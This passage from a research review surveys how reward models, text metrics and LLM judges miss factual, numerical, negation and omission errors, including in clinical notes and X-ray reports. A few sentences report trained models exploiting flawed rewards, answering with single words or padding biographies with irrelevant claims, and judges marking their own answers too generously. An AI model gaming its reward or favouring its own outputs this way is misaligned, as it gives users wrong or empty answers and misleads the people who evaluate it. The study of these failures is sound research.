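Developers can also score an answer piece by piece, so that good sentences don't outweigh a bad one. A step-level reward model, often called a process reward model, scores each step of a solution separately. PRMBench tests such models on mathematical solutions with several types of inserted errors. Its score, out of 100, combines F1 on the correct steps with F1 on the wrong ones. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) reports PRMBench scores, including those for a model that the researchers retrained on step labels generated from planning problems.

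| Type of flaw | Skywork-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Qwen model, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step conflicts with an established fact | 69.4 | 71.8 | 73.7 |
| Step looks right but has a subtle error | 65.8 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| Step leaves out a necessary condition | 60.9 | 57.6 | 60.2 |
| All types | 65.1 | 65.5 | 67.5 |

Missing conditions were the hardest of these three errors for every model to detect. Similarly, GPT-4-Turbo missed more deleted facts than altered ones. Retraining helped only slightly. Scoring every step therefore does not solve the problem, even in mathematics, where each step is either valid or not.

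Errors in factual text are even harder for reward models to find. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) had people label each sentence in answers to real queries from Tencent's search engine, then trained several reward models to find the incorrect sentences using supporting documents. On incorrect sentences, a model trained on whole answers reached an F1 of only 0.26, compared with 0.32 for one trained on individual sentences and 0.34 for the best version of the paper's method.

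About 87% of answers in this collection were labelled correct. If 13% of sentences were wrong, an evaluator that flagged every sentence would have an F1 of 0.23, and the weakest model scored hardly better. The errors were natural and could be very subtle. In the researchers' example, an answer gives 1949 as the year George Orwell wrote *1984*. He wrote it in 1948, and the supporting document gives 1949 as the year of publication.

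A general language model that checks sentences can miss similar errors. *Beyond Math and Code* (Fan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) shows three false sentences that GPT-4o-mini accepted. One gives the ZIP code of Ronkonkoma, New York, as 11777 instead of 11779. Another lists Jennifer Coolidge instead of Maria Bello in the cast of the film *Grown Ups*, and the third names Ella Fitzgerald's mother as "Height Fitzgerald". Fan and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate errors that their method caught, so the cases don't measure how often GPT-4o-mini fails.

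Their method rewards a sentence according to how often its subject and object appear near each other in Wikipedia. None of the three false pairs appears there, so each sentence lost points. But these counts are a rough guide to truth. When the researchers checked 700 sentences by hand, 24% of those with a count of zero were correct, and 19% of those with a count of 20 or more were wrong.

The method also discards the words that connect the two names, so "Maria Bello appears in *Grown Ups*" and "Maria Bello does not appear in *Grown Ups*" would normally receive the same reward. Fan and colleagues tried adding the connecting words to the search, but the language model they trained this way answered fewer trivia questions correctly (61.3%, compared with 66.2%).

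### What training does with these gaps

A reward model's errors matter mainly because the model is used to select answers and train language models. Their effect on selection is well measured. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models choose the best of 16 answers to questions from seven benchmarks. The models' scores on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with the accuracy of the chosen answers, and scores on its factual part were the best predictor, so reward models that miss factual errors tend to select worse answers.

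The effect on training is less clear. Malik and colleagues also used 17 reward models to train a language model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. The table shows four of the results, and its two result columns use different sets of tasks.

| Reward model | Score on RewardBench 2 | Result when selecting from 16 answers | Result after training |
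|---|---|---|---|
| Same model family, good score | 68.7 | 52.4 | 59.8 |
| Same family, modest score | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Same family, trained on reversed preferences | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Different starting model, top score | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

In one study, a very poor reward model harmed training results, but a good one worked no better than a modest one. A mismatch between the reward model and the language model affected results more than a difference of nearly 20 points in benchmark score. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench scores and results after training, but they tested only four reward models and the correlation was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Both studies measured general ability in areas such as maths and code, so neither shows whether the trained models made more small factual errors.

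Studies that train models specifically for factual accuracy come closer. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) repeated five such training methods on one Llama model. None significantly outperformed the original model overall, and two lowered its accuracy by about 25 and 18 points on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

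The harm from these flawed rewards was measured, but the flaws were not subtle. One method rewarded short answers so strongly that the model often replied to requests for long text with a single word. Another rewarded any claim the evidence supported, even if it was irrelevant, and 36% of the resulting biographies contained irrelevant claims.

Fan and colleagues compared their method with four others that use language models or similar checkers to reward factual sentences. Two lowered average accuracy on three of the four models tested, and a third lowered it on all four. The remaining method raised it on every model, so an imperfect checker can still be useful. Ma and colleagues also report large gains in correctness from training with their reward model, despite its low F1 on incorrect sentences.

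The drops in score do not measure the number of new errors either, because one method taught a model to decline more questions, and a refusal scores zero. The scoring could also miss some reversals. On four of the five benchmarks, Fan and colleagues accepted any answer that contained the reference answer or formed part of it, so "not guilty" would be marked correct when the reference answer was "guilty".

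None of these studies counted wrong numbers or reversed claims before and after training against a reward model known to miss them, so it is an inference that such training produces more of these errors. The most direct evidence comes from translation, where choosing outputs with a single metric made accuracy worse for most language pairs, but that study did not count number or negation errors separately.

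The inference is also weaker than it may seem, because a reward model that hardly penalises wrong figures gives a language model little incentive to correct them but doesn't reward it for introducing them. In the Schrödinger example, correcting the wrong word would earn 0.01 points and adding the remark earned 0.19, so training would mostly encourage longer answers. Errors should become more common only where they accompany something the reward model scores highly. That could be length, because longer answers make more claims that could be wrong, or it could be confident, exact figures.

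## Clinical text judged against doctors' assessments

Most of the tests described so far treat every inserted error as serious, although a changed number can be trivial or fatal. Medicine allows a stricter test, because doctors can say whether a change would alter a patient's care. Researchers can then measure how often an evaluator flags harmful errors and how often it accepts harmless differences.

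Doctors do not always agree with each other, though. Developers often validate metrics for radiology reports on ReXVal, a collection in which six radiologists counted the errors in candidate reports. In *ReEvalMed*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) calculated how well the radiologists' counts correlated with each other. For harmful errors, the correlations ranged from 0.12 to 0.55, depending on the kind of error and how the reports had been chosen. Correlations for harmless errors were mostly lower. Matching such noisy counts is weak evidence that a metric is clinically reliable, so the researchers built a test from single, known changes instead.

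### Harmful and harmless changes to X-ray reports

Li and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, rewrite 70 chest X-ray reports, changing one aspect at a time. Clinicians reviewed all 400 resulting pairs. The change could affect diagnosis or treatment in half of the pairs and was harmless in the other half.

The changes are omissions, fabrications or inaccuracies in 12 aspects of a report. There are 60 pairs each for location, severity, description and comparison with earlier scans, and 20 each for negation, measurements, imaging method, internal contradictions, uncertainty, terminology, typing errors and style. The table gives some of the researchers' examples. A pneumothorax is air trapped around a lung, a pleural effusion is fluid around it, and the carina is the point where the windpipe divides.

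| Aspect | Harmful change | Harmless change |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | "No evidence of pneumothorax" → "Pneumothorax is present" | "No pleural effusion is seen" → "There is no definite pleural effusion" |
| Location | left-sided rib fractures → right rib fractures | "left retrocardiac opacity" → "opacity behind the heart on the left side" |
| Severity | mildly enlarged heart → severely enlarged heart | severe enlargement → moderate-to-severe enlargement |
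| Measurement | 3-cm mass → 8-cm mass | breathing tube within 1 cm of the carina → within 0.9 cm |

Nine metrics then compared each rewrite with the original report. The table below gives their average scores out of 100, first for harmful changes and then for harmless ones. A good metric gives harmless changes much higher scores. The location and severity columns cover only inaccuracies, and each column after "All pairs" is based on just ten harmful and ten harmless pairs.

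| Metric | What it compares | All pairs | Negation | Location | Severity | Measurement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | word sequences | 78 / 42 | 83 / 25 | 88 / 57 | 90 / 0 | 92 / 49 |
| ROUGE-L | word sequences | 88 / 66 | 89 / 47 | 94 / 72 | 95 / 62 | 96 / 71 |
| METEOR | words and related words | 89 / 70 | 91 / 49 | 96 / 80 | 95 / 42 | 97 / 82 |
| BERTScore | word vectors | 97 / 93 | 98 / 89 | 99 / 95 | 99 / 90 | 99 / 94 |
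| AlignScore | whether one text supports the other | 72 / 63 | 79 / 61 | 51 / 89 | 71 / 52 | 78 / 26 |
| RaTEScore | medical terms | 89 / 76 | 92 / 65 | 93 / 78 | 90 / 75 | 97 / 78 |
| RadGraph-F1 | findings and how they relate | 81 / 59 | 89 / 39 | 90 / 61 | 87 / 44 | 92 / 64 |
| CheXbert-F1 | labels for 14 chest conditions | 88 / 90 | 69 / 84 | 100 / 95 | 95 / 95 | 94 / 95 |
| GREEN | errors listed by a language model | 74 / 75 | 81 / 83 | 67 / 78 | 74 / 60 | 84 / 90 |

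Seven of the nine metrics gave harmful rewrites a higher average score than harmless ones. The other two, CheXbert and GREEN, correctly scored harmless rewrites higher, but by less than 3 points.

CheXbert records whether each of 14 conditions is present, absent or uncertain, so its score changes when a rewrite reverses a negation. It has no label for the side of the body, so it gave reports with the wrong location an almost perfect score. AlignScore did best on wrong locations but gave harmless changes to measurements a score of only 26.

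These averages exaggerate the metrics' failure, however, because the harmful pairs share far more text than the harmless ones. Li and colleagues kept most of the surrounding report in the harmful pairs but often cut the harmless pairs down to the altered phrase, so that metrics wouldn't score harmless pairs highly just because the reports looked alike. BLEU's score of 0 for harmless changes of severity reflects this, since two short phrases may have no sequence of four words in common.

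The harmful half is still informative on its own. Real reports are long, and a good draft will share most of its content with the reference. BERTScore gave reports with a wrong measurement an average of 99, which shows how little one wrong size lowers the score when a metric evaluates the text as a whole.

Li and colleagues also tested whether scores fall as errors get worse, using four reports with five levels of damage each. Every metric scored a report with one harmful error higher than a report with minor, harmless inaccuracies, and a report that contradicted itself higher than one with several separate errors. The researchers think this is because the harmless inaccuracies changed more words than the single harmful error, and a contradiction needs only one added sentence. Four reports are too few to measure the size of the effect, but its direction matches the results for translation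 metrics.

### Judges that flag too much

Language-model judges made the opposite mistake on the same 400 pairs. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models each original report with its rewrite and asked them to list every difference and rate its severity. A pair counted as flagged if the judge rated at least one difference significant or critical. A second set-up split the task into two prompts, one for listing the differences and one for rating their severity.

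The table gives the share of the 200 harmful changes that each judge flagged, followed by the share of the 200 harmless changes that it correctly rated insignificant.

| Judge | One prompt | Two prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% / 84.0% | 98.0% / 51.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.5% / 42.5% | 95.0% / 69.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.0% / 57.5% | 65.0% / 79.5% |
| Qwen3-Max | 97.0% / 53.5% | 96.5% / 45.0% |
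| LingShu-32B (medical) | 99.5% / 64.0% | 97.5% / 5.5% |
| Hulu-Med-32B (medical) | 100.0% / 23.0% | 96.0% / 52.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 96.5% / 8.0% | 95.5% / 9.0% |
| MedGemma-4B (medical) | 49.0% / 9.0% | 67.0% / 67.5% |

With a single prompt, seven of the eight judges caught more than 90% of the harmful changes. This agrees with earlier evidence that capable judges rarely miss an inserted error when they have a trusted text and a narrow question. But most also treated many harmless rewordings as dangerous, and GPT-5.1 got 57.5% of the harmless pairs wrong. Almost any machine-written report differs from a doctor's in harmless ways, so a hospital using this judge as a filter would have to recheck a large share of good reports.

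Splitting the task into two prompts did not reliably help. With two prompts, GPT-5.1 accepted more harmless changes and still caught nearly as many harmful ones, but LingShu-32B went from accepting 64% of harmless changes to almost none. Gemini 3 Pro accepted more harmless changes, but the share of harmful changes it missed rose from 6% to 35%.

Lu and colleagues also converted ordinary metric scores into yes-or-no verdicts, choosing for each metric the threshold that best balanced the two tasks. BLEU was right on 19% of each half. Random guessing would be right on 50%, and reversing all of BLEU's verdicts would be right on 81%. The amount of shared text therefore predicts most of the answers in this test, for reasons unrelated to medicine. The language models had no information about this pattern, so it does not explain their high detection rates. However, the missing context could have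 led them to treat harmless changes as more important.

A small check on another collection suggests that tolerance of harmless changes depends heavily on the material. Lu and colleagues made 25 harmful and 25 harmless pairs from Open-i, a set of shorter and simpler chest X-ray reports. Qwen3-8B tolerated 76% of the harmless changes, up from 8% in the earlier test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made no mistakes.

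### Small metrics trained to tell the difference

To correct the imbalance, Lu and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 4,000 new pairs, half harmful and half harmless. A clinician checked 400 of them and accepted 93%. The rejected pairs included a "harmful" rewrite identical to the original and a supposed contradiction that was only a change of style. The researchers then trained two small models on the pairs, first to produce the right kind of output and then to prefer the correct severity label over the opposite one.

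| Model and set-up | Before training (flagged / tolerated) | After training (flagged / tolerated) |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B, one prompt | 49.0% / 9.0% | 75.5% / 80.0% |
| MedGemma-4B, two prompts | 67.0% / 67.5% | 66.5% / 90.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, one prompt | 96.5% / 8.0% | 86.0% / 39.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, two prompts | 95.5% / 9.0% | 78.5% / 70.5% |

Training made three of the four set-ups more balanced, and the best result is impressive for a model with 4 billion parameters. The fourth, MedGemma-4B with two prompts, had been almost perfectly balanced and became much more tolerant without catching more of the harmful changes. Lu and colleagues say that their best metrics surpass medical models with 32 billion parameters, which is true of balance but not of average accuracy. Untrained LingShu-32B with one prompt averaged 81.8% over the two tasks, against 78.5% for the best trained metric, although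 the margins of error overlap. CRIMSON, a metric that scores errors by severity, did about as well as the trained models.

Balancing the two error rates is also a questionable goal, because an unnecessary check takes a radiologist a few minutes while a missed pneumothorax can kill. With two prompts, untrained Qwen3-8B missed 9 of the 200 harmful changes, and the trained version missed 43. The trained metric might still be more useful, because nobody can act on a judge that flags nine in ten harmless reports. But a hospital would want to choose that trade-off itself, and it can't see the trade-off from the average of the two rates.

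The training data are also not fully independent of the test data, because Claude derived its definitions of harmful and harmless changes from the ReEvalMed test pairs, though it was instructed not to copy or paraphrase them. The models may therefore fit this benchmark's definition of harm better than another hospital's.

### A good F1 with almost no pairs right

Judges often have to check a clinical note without a reference. Zhang and Beheshti (2026), in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, tested 15 models this way on 680 pairs of notes in English, Chinese and Japanese. The notes in each pair differ by one sentence. In one example, the wrong note has the bacterium *Streptococcus pneumoniae* where the correct one has *Haemophilus influenzae*. The models received one note at a time and classified it as containing an error or not.

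Tests of this kind usually report F1. Zhang and Beheshti also counted the pairs in which a model flagged the note with the error and cleared the correct one. Random guessing would get both notes right in 25% of pairs.

An invented example shows how far apart the two measures can be. Three evaluators each check 100 pairs, or 200 notes.

| Evaluator | Wrong notes flagged | Right notes flagged | F1 | Pairs right |
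|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags nearly everything | 96 | 94 | 0.66 | 6 at most |
| Flags selectively | 60 | 20 | 0.67 | 40 to 60 |
| Tosses a coin | 50 | 50 | 0.50 | about 25 |

The evaluator that flags nearly everything has a recall of 96% and a precision of 51% (96 of its 190 flags are correct), which gives an F1 of 0.66. But it clears only six of the correct notes, so it gets at most six pairs right. The selective evaluator has almost the same F1 and gets at least 40 pairs right. F1 hardly separates the two because it doesn't count correct notes that an evaluator clears.

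Results for real models were much like those in the first row. Thirteen of the 15 models got fewer than 25% of pairs right on average, although F1 reached 0.80 in some runs.

| Model | Wrong notes flagged | Right notes cleared | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-32B | 69.4% | 51.4% | 28.0% |
| UltraMedical 70B (medical) | 47.0% | 73.5% | 25.7% |
| MedGemma 27B (medical) | 61.2% | 56.0% | 23.1% |
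| Gemma 3-27B | 85.2% | 21.0% | 10.2% |
| Gemma 3-4B | 94.2% | 7.2% | 4.6% |

On the largest English set, the three models with the highest F1 had the lowest shares of correct pairs. A hospital that chose a model by F1 would have picked one of the three worst at telling a faulty note from a sound one.

MedGemma 27B scored below chance on pairs, yet it judged about 59% of individual notes correctly. Both results are possible because the notes in a pair are nearly identical, and a model tends to give them the same verdict. Qwen 3-32B gave different verdicts in only about a third of pairs, but when it did, it was right roughly four times out of five. Most of these models have some ability to recognise the errors, but it is too weak to overcome their bias toward one answer, whether yes or no.

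The models often cite the relevant sentence, too. Zhang and Beheshti examined the pairs in the largest English set where a model had flagged both notes. On average, the model had cited the faulty sentence in the note with the error in 70% of these pairs. In 38% of the pairs, it had also cited the corresponding sentence in the correct note, so it had found the relevant sentence but failed to distinguish the faulty version from the correct one.

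How often a model flagged notes varied with the language and the prompt. Qwen 3-8B flagged 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones. When Zhang and Beheshti told the models to prefer "no error" in doubtful cases, seven of the 15 switched from flagging most notes to flagging few on at least one collection. At least 13 models still got fewer than 25% of pairs right with either prompt, so changing how strict the instruction was mainly replaced one kind of mistake with another.

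These models are small by current standards, with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Zhang and Beheshti chose models that hospitals can run on their own computers to protect patients' data. GPT-5 mini, the only commercial model they tried, got 42.3% of pairs right on the largest English set, compared with 24.3% for the best of the others. Its F1 was an unremarkable 0.66. Stronger models would probably do better still. Finding the errors also requires medical knowledge, because the model has no transcript or test result to compare with the note. The study therefore provides little evidence about judges that have a source.

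### Facts that are missing from the note

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* tests judges that can check a draft of a doctor's note against the transcript of the consultation. AI scribes listen to the consultation and write the draft. Three audits that the paper cites found that omissions made up between 54% and 86% of the errors in such notes.

The researchers compared 98 clinician-written reference notes from two public collections with their transcripts. Every note differed materially from its transcript, with an average of 7 to 11 discrepancies per note, so the notes could not be used as correct references without repair. The researchers listed the facts in each transcript, corrected the notes to match, and then made one change at a time. The main test has 293 pairs in which the changed note omits a fact and 202 in which it adds or alters one.

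Eight judge designs used the same GPT-family model but differed in whether the prompt asked only for accuracy or also for completeness, whether the judge gave a verdict or a score, and whether it answered once or eight times. The researchers measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the sound one, counting ties as half, so that 0.50 is chance. The eight designs reached 0.79 to 0.94 when facts were added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when facts were missing.

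Even the best design, which asked about completeness and averaged eight scores, had this pattern:

| Change to the note | Flawed note scored lower |
|---|---|
| Fact added or altered | 0.94 |
| Fact removed completely | 0.69 |
| Fact removed, with a fragment left behind | 0.61 |
| Fact removed in one place but stated in another | 0.53 |

Some of the judge's misses in the last row may be defensible. A note that still mentions an allergy under another heading may be good enough, so a judge might reasonably score it the same, and a good note need not include everything in the transcript. But the judge also did poorly on facts that the researchers had graded critical, scoring 0.68.

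The results were worse when the judge saw one note at a time, as it would in real use. The two designs that flagged the most notes flagged 40% to 42% of those with a missing fact, but also 32% of the sound ones. The best design flagged 8.3% of the notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of the sound ones, a difference that could easily be noise. When the researchers added completeness to a similar prompt and ran it on clinical texts whose only errors were wrong statements, the judge flagged more of both the faulty and the sound texts but separated them no better.

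Listing the facts in the transcript and then checking each against the note worked better. One version of this method caught 24.6% of the notes with a missing fact, with false alarms on 2.7% of sound notes. A single long prompt with the same procedure and more room for reasoning caught 36.9%, with 6.2% false alarms, but still missed almost two thirds of the notes with a missing fact.

There are reasons for caution about the exact figures. All eight designs ran with reasoning switched off to save money. A Gemini model whose reasoning could not be switched off did better on single notes, catching about 20% of omissions with false alarms below 4%. The lead author also works for Composo, a company that uses one of the tested judges in its own evaluations. There is much less doubt that the judges are worse at detecting missing facts than added or altered ones. With two of the designs, the Gemini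 model reached 0.95 and 0.96 on added or altered facts, but 0.55 and 0.68 on missing ones. GPT-4-Turbo had already shown the same weakness on general text.

A judge's overall detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it detects any one kind of error. Most of the errors in this report are of the kind that is easier to detect. A wrong dose is an altered fact, and so in effect is a dropped "not", because the sentence that remains is false and a judge can compare it with the transcript. An omission such as a missing allergy is harder to detect because it leaves no false sentence to check. This difficulty with omissions may be specific to automated judges. In a study of AI-drafted messages to patients, which the paper cites, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of either.

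### What agreement with doctors can hide

Many studies report that judges agree well with doctors, and some of this evidence is strong. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) had judges rate summaries of real patient records on nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and brevity. They measured agreement with seven clinicians' ratings using the intraclass correlation coefficient, on which 1 is perfect. OpenAI's o3-mini reached 0.82. Replacing one clinician with the judge did not significantly change the panel's reliability. The judge took 22 seconds and cost about five cents per summary, while a clinician took ten minutes.

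In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, a judge classified an AI system's replies to real patients' questions about surgery and agreed with physicians 93.1% of the time (kappa 0.85). *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* concludes that a panel of judges can reliably reproduce doctors' fact-checking of clinical summaries. Agreement at this level is very useful for comparing two summarising systems or noticing that a new version has got worse.

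A judge can agree closely with doctors and still miss dangerous errors. Suppose a judge rates 100 summaries on nine qualities, and five of the summaries contain a wrong dose. The doctors give those five summaries 2 out of 5 for accuracy, the judge gives them full marks, and all the other ratings match. They agree on 895 of 900 ratings, or 99.4%, even though the judge missed every wrong dose. Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but it doesn't give a disagreement about a fatal error more weight than one of the same size about a trivial error.

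Croxford and colleagues' main result has this limitation. It pools the nine qualities over 40 test summaries and compares the median score from seven clinicians with the median from seven runs of the judge, which smooths out an occasional lapse. Forty summaries are also too few to measure recall precisely for rare, harmful errors.

Raw agreement can mislead even when a model judges only one quality. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) cites earlier work in which a medical model agreed with people 89% of the time on whether an answer had left something out. If people had judged 89% of the answers complete, a model that never reported an omission would have agreed with them just as often.

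Results for separate qualities are more informative, and they tend to show weaker agreement where harm is at stake. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a panel of judges scored within one point of clinicians 93% of the time on conversation quality but 79% on clinical safety, the lowest of six qualities. When the judges and clinicians disagreed, the judges were usually stricter. *Artificial Authority*, a review of judges in health care, also finds closer agreement on concrete matters such as factual support than on how harmful an answer seems.

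Missing information is a weak point here as well. *Prompting Strategies for Readability Alignment* compares a judge's ratings of answers to questions about eye problems with those of a senior ophthalmologist and a trainee.

| Raters compared | Kappa for accuracy | Kappa for completeness |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and senior doctor | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Judge and trainee | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Senior doctor and trainee | 0.66 | 0.57 |

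The judge agreed with each doctor on accuracy more closely than the doctors agreed with each other. It agreed with them less on completeness. This is partly because completeness is harder to judge, since the doctors also agreed less about it, but the judge's agreement fell much further than theirs.

A judge can also disagree often with experts yet miss few errors. In *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, six open-weight models judged German clinical texts. Replacing the expert panel with these judges changed 57.2% of the ratings and reversed 41.7% of the comparisons between two texts, yet the judges missed only 10.2% of the clinical errors. Someone who looked only at agreement would have rejected judges that caught most errors, while the miss rate alone might have led them to trust the judges too much.

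Doctors also differ from judges in how they handle doubt. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians and nine judges mark answers from five language models to 3,800 German medical exam-style questions. They could mark an answer correct or incorrect, or abstain if they lacked the expertise to decide. On a subset that all ten physicians marked, the best judge, Gemini 3 Flash, agreed with the physicians' majority almost as closely as an individual physician agreed with the other nine (kappas of 0.69 and 0.71).

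These figures leave out every abstention. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of the answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of those to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini gave a definite verdict on all 19,000 answers. A neurologist may have good reason to abstain from a question about children's medicine that a language model can answer, so this isn't necessarily overconfidence. But it means a clinic can't count on these models to send the hard cases to a doctor.

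Four of the five judges that marked their own answers were also too generous, accepting 8 to 16 percentage points more of them than judges from other model families did. Croxford and colleagues saw no such favouritism, and GPT-4o often marked its own summaries more harshly than another judge did.

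## Why evaluators miss these errors

Neural metrics, reward models and prompted judges work in different ways, so one cause is unlikely to explain all their misses. Four explanations have some support. Severe errors may be too rare to affect training or validation. The language models inside evaluators may represent correct and incorrect texts too similarly. An evaluator may not have the document needed to detect the error. The human scores used to train an evaluator may not penalise the error enough. Researchers have directly tested the effect of a missing document, but much of the evidence for the other explanations is indirect.

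### Rarity

Suppose people score translations out of 100. Each score is the text's ordinary quality minus a penalty of d points if the text contains a severe error. Quality varies between texts with standard deviation s, and the error occurs with probability p, however good the text is otherwise. An evaluator that measures ordinary quality perfectly but never notices the error has this correlation with the human scores:

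correlation = s / √(s² + p(1 − p)d²)

Quality and the penalty vary independently, so their variances add, and the variance of the human scores is s² + p(1 − p)d². The evaluator's scores share only the quality part, so their covariance with the human scores is s². Dividing s² by the product of the two standard deviations gives the formula.

The table uses s = 10 and d = 25.

| Share of texts with the error | Correlation of an evaluator that never notices it |
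|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.997 |
| 1% | 0.97 |
| 10% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.62 |
| 92% | 0.83 |

If one text in 100 has a severe error, an evaluator that misses all such errors still reaches a correlation of 0.97. The last row uses the rate of clinically impactful errors in the AI-translated Somali discharge instructions. The correlation in that row is higher than at a 50% error rate because a penalty that nearly every text receives hardly affects how scores vary.

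A developer who chooses by correlation may even pick the more dangerous evaluator. Suppose a second evaluator catches every severe error and deducts the full 25 points, but its estimates of ordinary quality have a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. At a severe-error rate of 1%, its correlation is 0.90, which is lower than that of the evaluator that misses every severe error.

Rarity weakens the training signal in the same way. Many neural metrics, including BLEURT, learn by reducing the squared difference between their scores and human ones, averaged over all examples. If one text in 100 has a severe error with a 25-point penalty, missing that penalty adds 625 to the loss on that text, or 6.25 on average. If the evaluator's quality estimates are also off by 5 points, that adds 25. Improving those estimates from 5 points off to 4 would lower the loss by 9, more than learning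 to catch every severe error would. In training with random batches of 32 texts, 72% of the batches would contain no severe error. Reward models average the Bradley-Terry loss over preference pairs, so they have the same problem if few of the preferences depend on an error such as a wrong dose.

The rarity of severe errors can explain why an evaluator learns about them slowly, but not why it would never learn about them. If 1% of texts contain a severe error, a million ratings would include 10,000 such texts. Squared loss also gives large misses extra weight, so even a weak signal may still be enough.

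The calculation shows that rarity could cause evaluators to miss these errors, but it doesn't measure how large the effect is. Moghe and colleagues complain that results averaged over large test sets give no insight into particular error types, but they did not test whether rarity is the cause. A proper test would be to train the same evaluator several times, changing only the share of training texts with errors.

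The closest evidence comes from Anschütz, Miguel Lozano and Groh (2023), in *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*. They further trained MPNet, a model that measures sentence similarity, on tens of thousands of sentence pairs, half of them faithful paraphrases and the rest mostly negations. They then measured how strongly its score reacted to the alterations in DEMETR, on a scale where an unrelated translation gets about 1.

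| Alteration | MPNet | MPNet after training on negations | BLEURT-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.14 | 0.65 | 0.15 |
| Antonym | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| Name replaced | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Number replaced | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Misspelling | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

With plenty of examples, the model learned to react to negation and, to some extent, to antonyms. It learned almost nothing about numbers and became less sensitive to names, which suggests that evaluators need examples of each kind of error. But the training also pushed every negated sentence away from its original, which ordinary human scores may not do, so the improvement could come from more consistent labels as well as from more examples. Amrhein and Sennrich retrained COMET on inserted errors, but this did not fully remove its insensitivity, so the rarity of these errors in training data is probably only part of the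 cause.

### Similar representations

Many neural metrics use a pretrained language model that turns a sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. If a sentence and its negation have nearly the same embedding, a score based on cosine similarity will hardly distinguish them.

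In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tested whether embedding models place a sentence closer to a related sentence or to its own negation. For the headline "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", for example, the related sentence was "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people had rated as almost equivalent, at 0.96 out of 1. Eight of nine models placed the headline closer to its negation than to this paraphrase, and the ninth rated both equally similar to the headline.

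This example is worse than the typical case. When people had rated two sentences 0.8 or higher for similarity, the ten models in the main test correctly placed them closer together than a sentence and its negation 77% of the time. When the rating was between 0.6 and 0.8, the models placed the sentence closer to its negation 52% of the time.

The embeddings do contain information about negation, but cosine similarity gives it little weight. Cao improved the models' handling of negation without retraining them, by giving more weight to the parts of the embedding that distinguish negations from paraphrases. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) points to the same conclusion for models that match text with images. It found that adding "not" to a text produces a fairly consistent shift of 31% of the embedding's length. For two embeddings of equal length, a shift of that size still leaves a cosine similarity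 of 1 − 0.31²/2, or about 0.95.

Embedding models may find other changes in meaning harder to detect than negation. *ALEE* (2026) tested them on minimal pairs with four kinds of altered meaning. Explicit negation was consistently easier to detect than swapped roles (who did what to whom), antonyms, and words replaced with more general ones. No model was perfect on any of the paper's three datasets.

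Numbers appear to be a more serious problem. Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, gave 13 embedding models questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" with two possible answers, one in which Investor Alice owns 20% and one in which she owns 5%. The models placed the question closer to the correct answer only 54% of the time, when random guessing would score 50%. Models built on large language models averaged 56%, and older designs averaged 51%. The best single result was 74%, for numbers such as 0.8, while accuracy on four-digit whole numbers averaged 50%.

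But this test is harder than checking a dose, because the model has to determine that 20 is more than 15, whereas an evaluator comparing a translation with its source only has to detect that 25 and 250 differ. A model could fail Deng and colleagues' test and still give the two answers quite different embeddings. MPNet's reaction of 0.01 to replaced numbers is more direct evidence that a changed number barely affects an embedding. Deng and colleagues believe the cause is training that focuses on whole-sentence meaning and neglects details, but they did not test this.

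These studies mostly concern raw embeddings. A metric trained on human scores can learn to give small differences more weight, which is probably why trained metrics beat BERTScore on ACES. But Moghe and colleagues found that trained metrics still depend heavily on shared wording. As the wrong translation became more similar to the reference than the right one was, accuracy fell much more steeply for metrics that use a reference than for those that don't. In another test set, the wrong translation reused most of the reference's words but changed its meaning. Metrics that use a reference preferred the right translation in about 53% of these pairs on average, compared with 62% for metrics that don't.

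Metrics can also give too little weight to the source, even when they receive it. COMET-22 did this on sentences like the one about the female baker, where the reference doesn't specify the person's sex. For stereotypically female jobs, it passed all 806 items in which the source specified a woman but only 19% of the 806 in which it specified a man, because it usually favoured the female version whatever the source specified. MetricX-23-QE-b, which works without a reference, passed 86% of the items about men and nearly all of those about women. A metric that underweights the source could miss a wrong dose whenever the reference is vague or wrong.

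### How newer models handle "not"

Large language models can also give negation too little weight when they answer questions. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (October 2026), Yoon, Lim and colleagues paired questions such as "What is the capital of India?" with negated versions such as "What is not the capital of India?" They counted how often a model's answer changed in the negated version, using only questions it had answered correctly in the original form.

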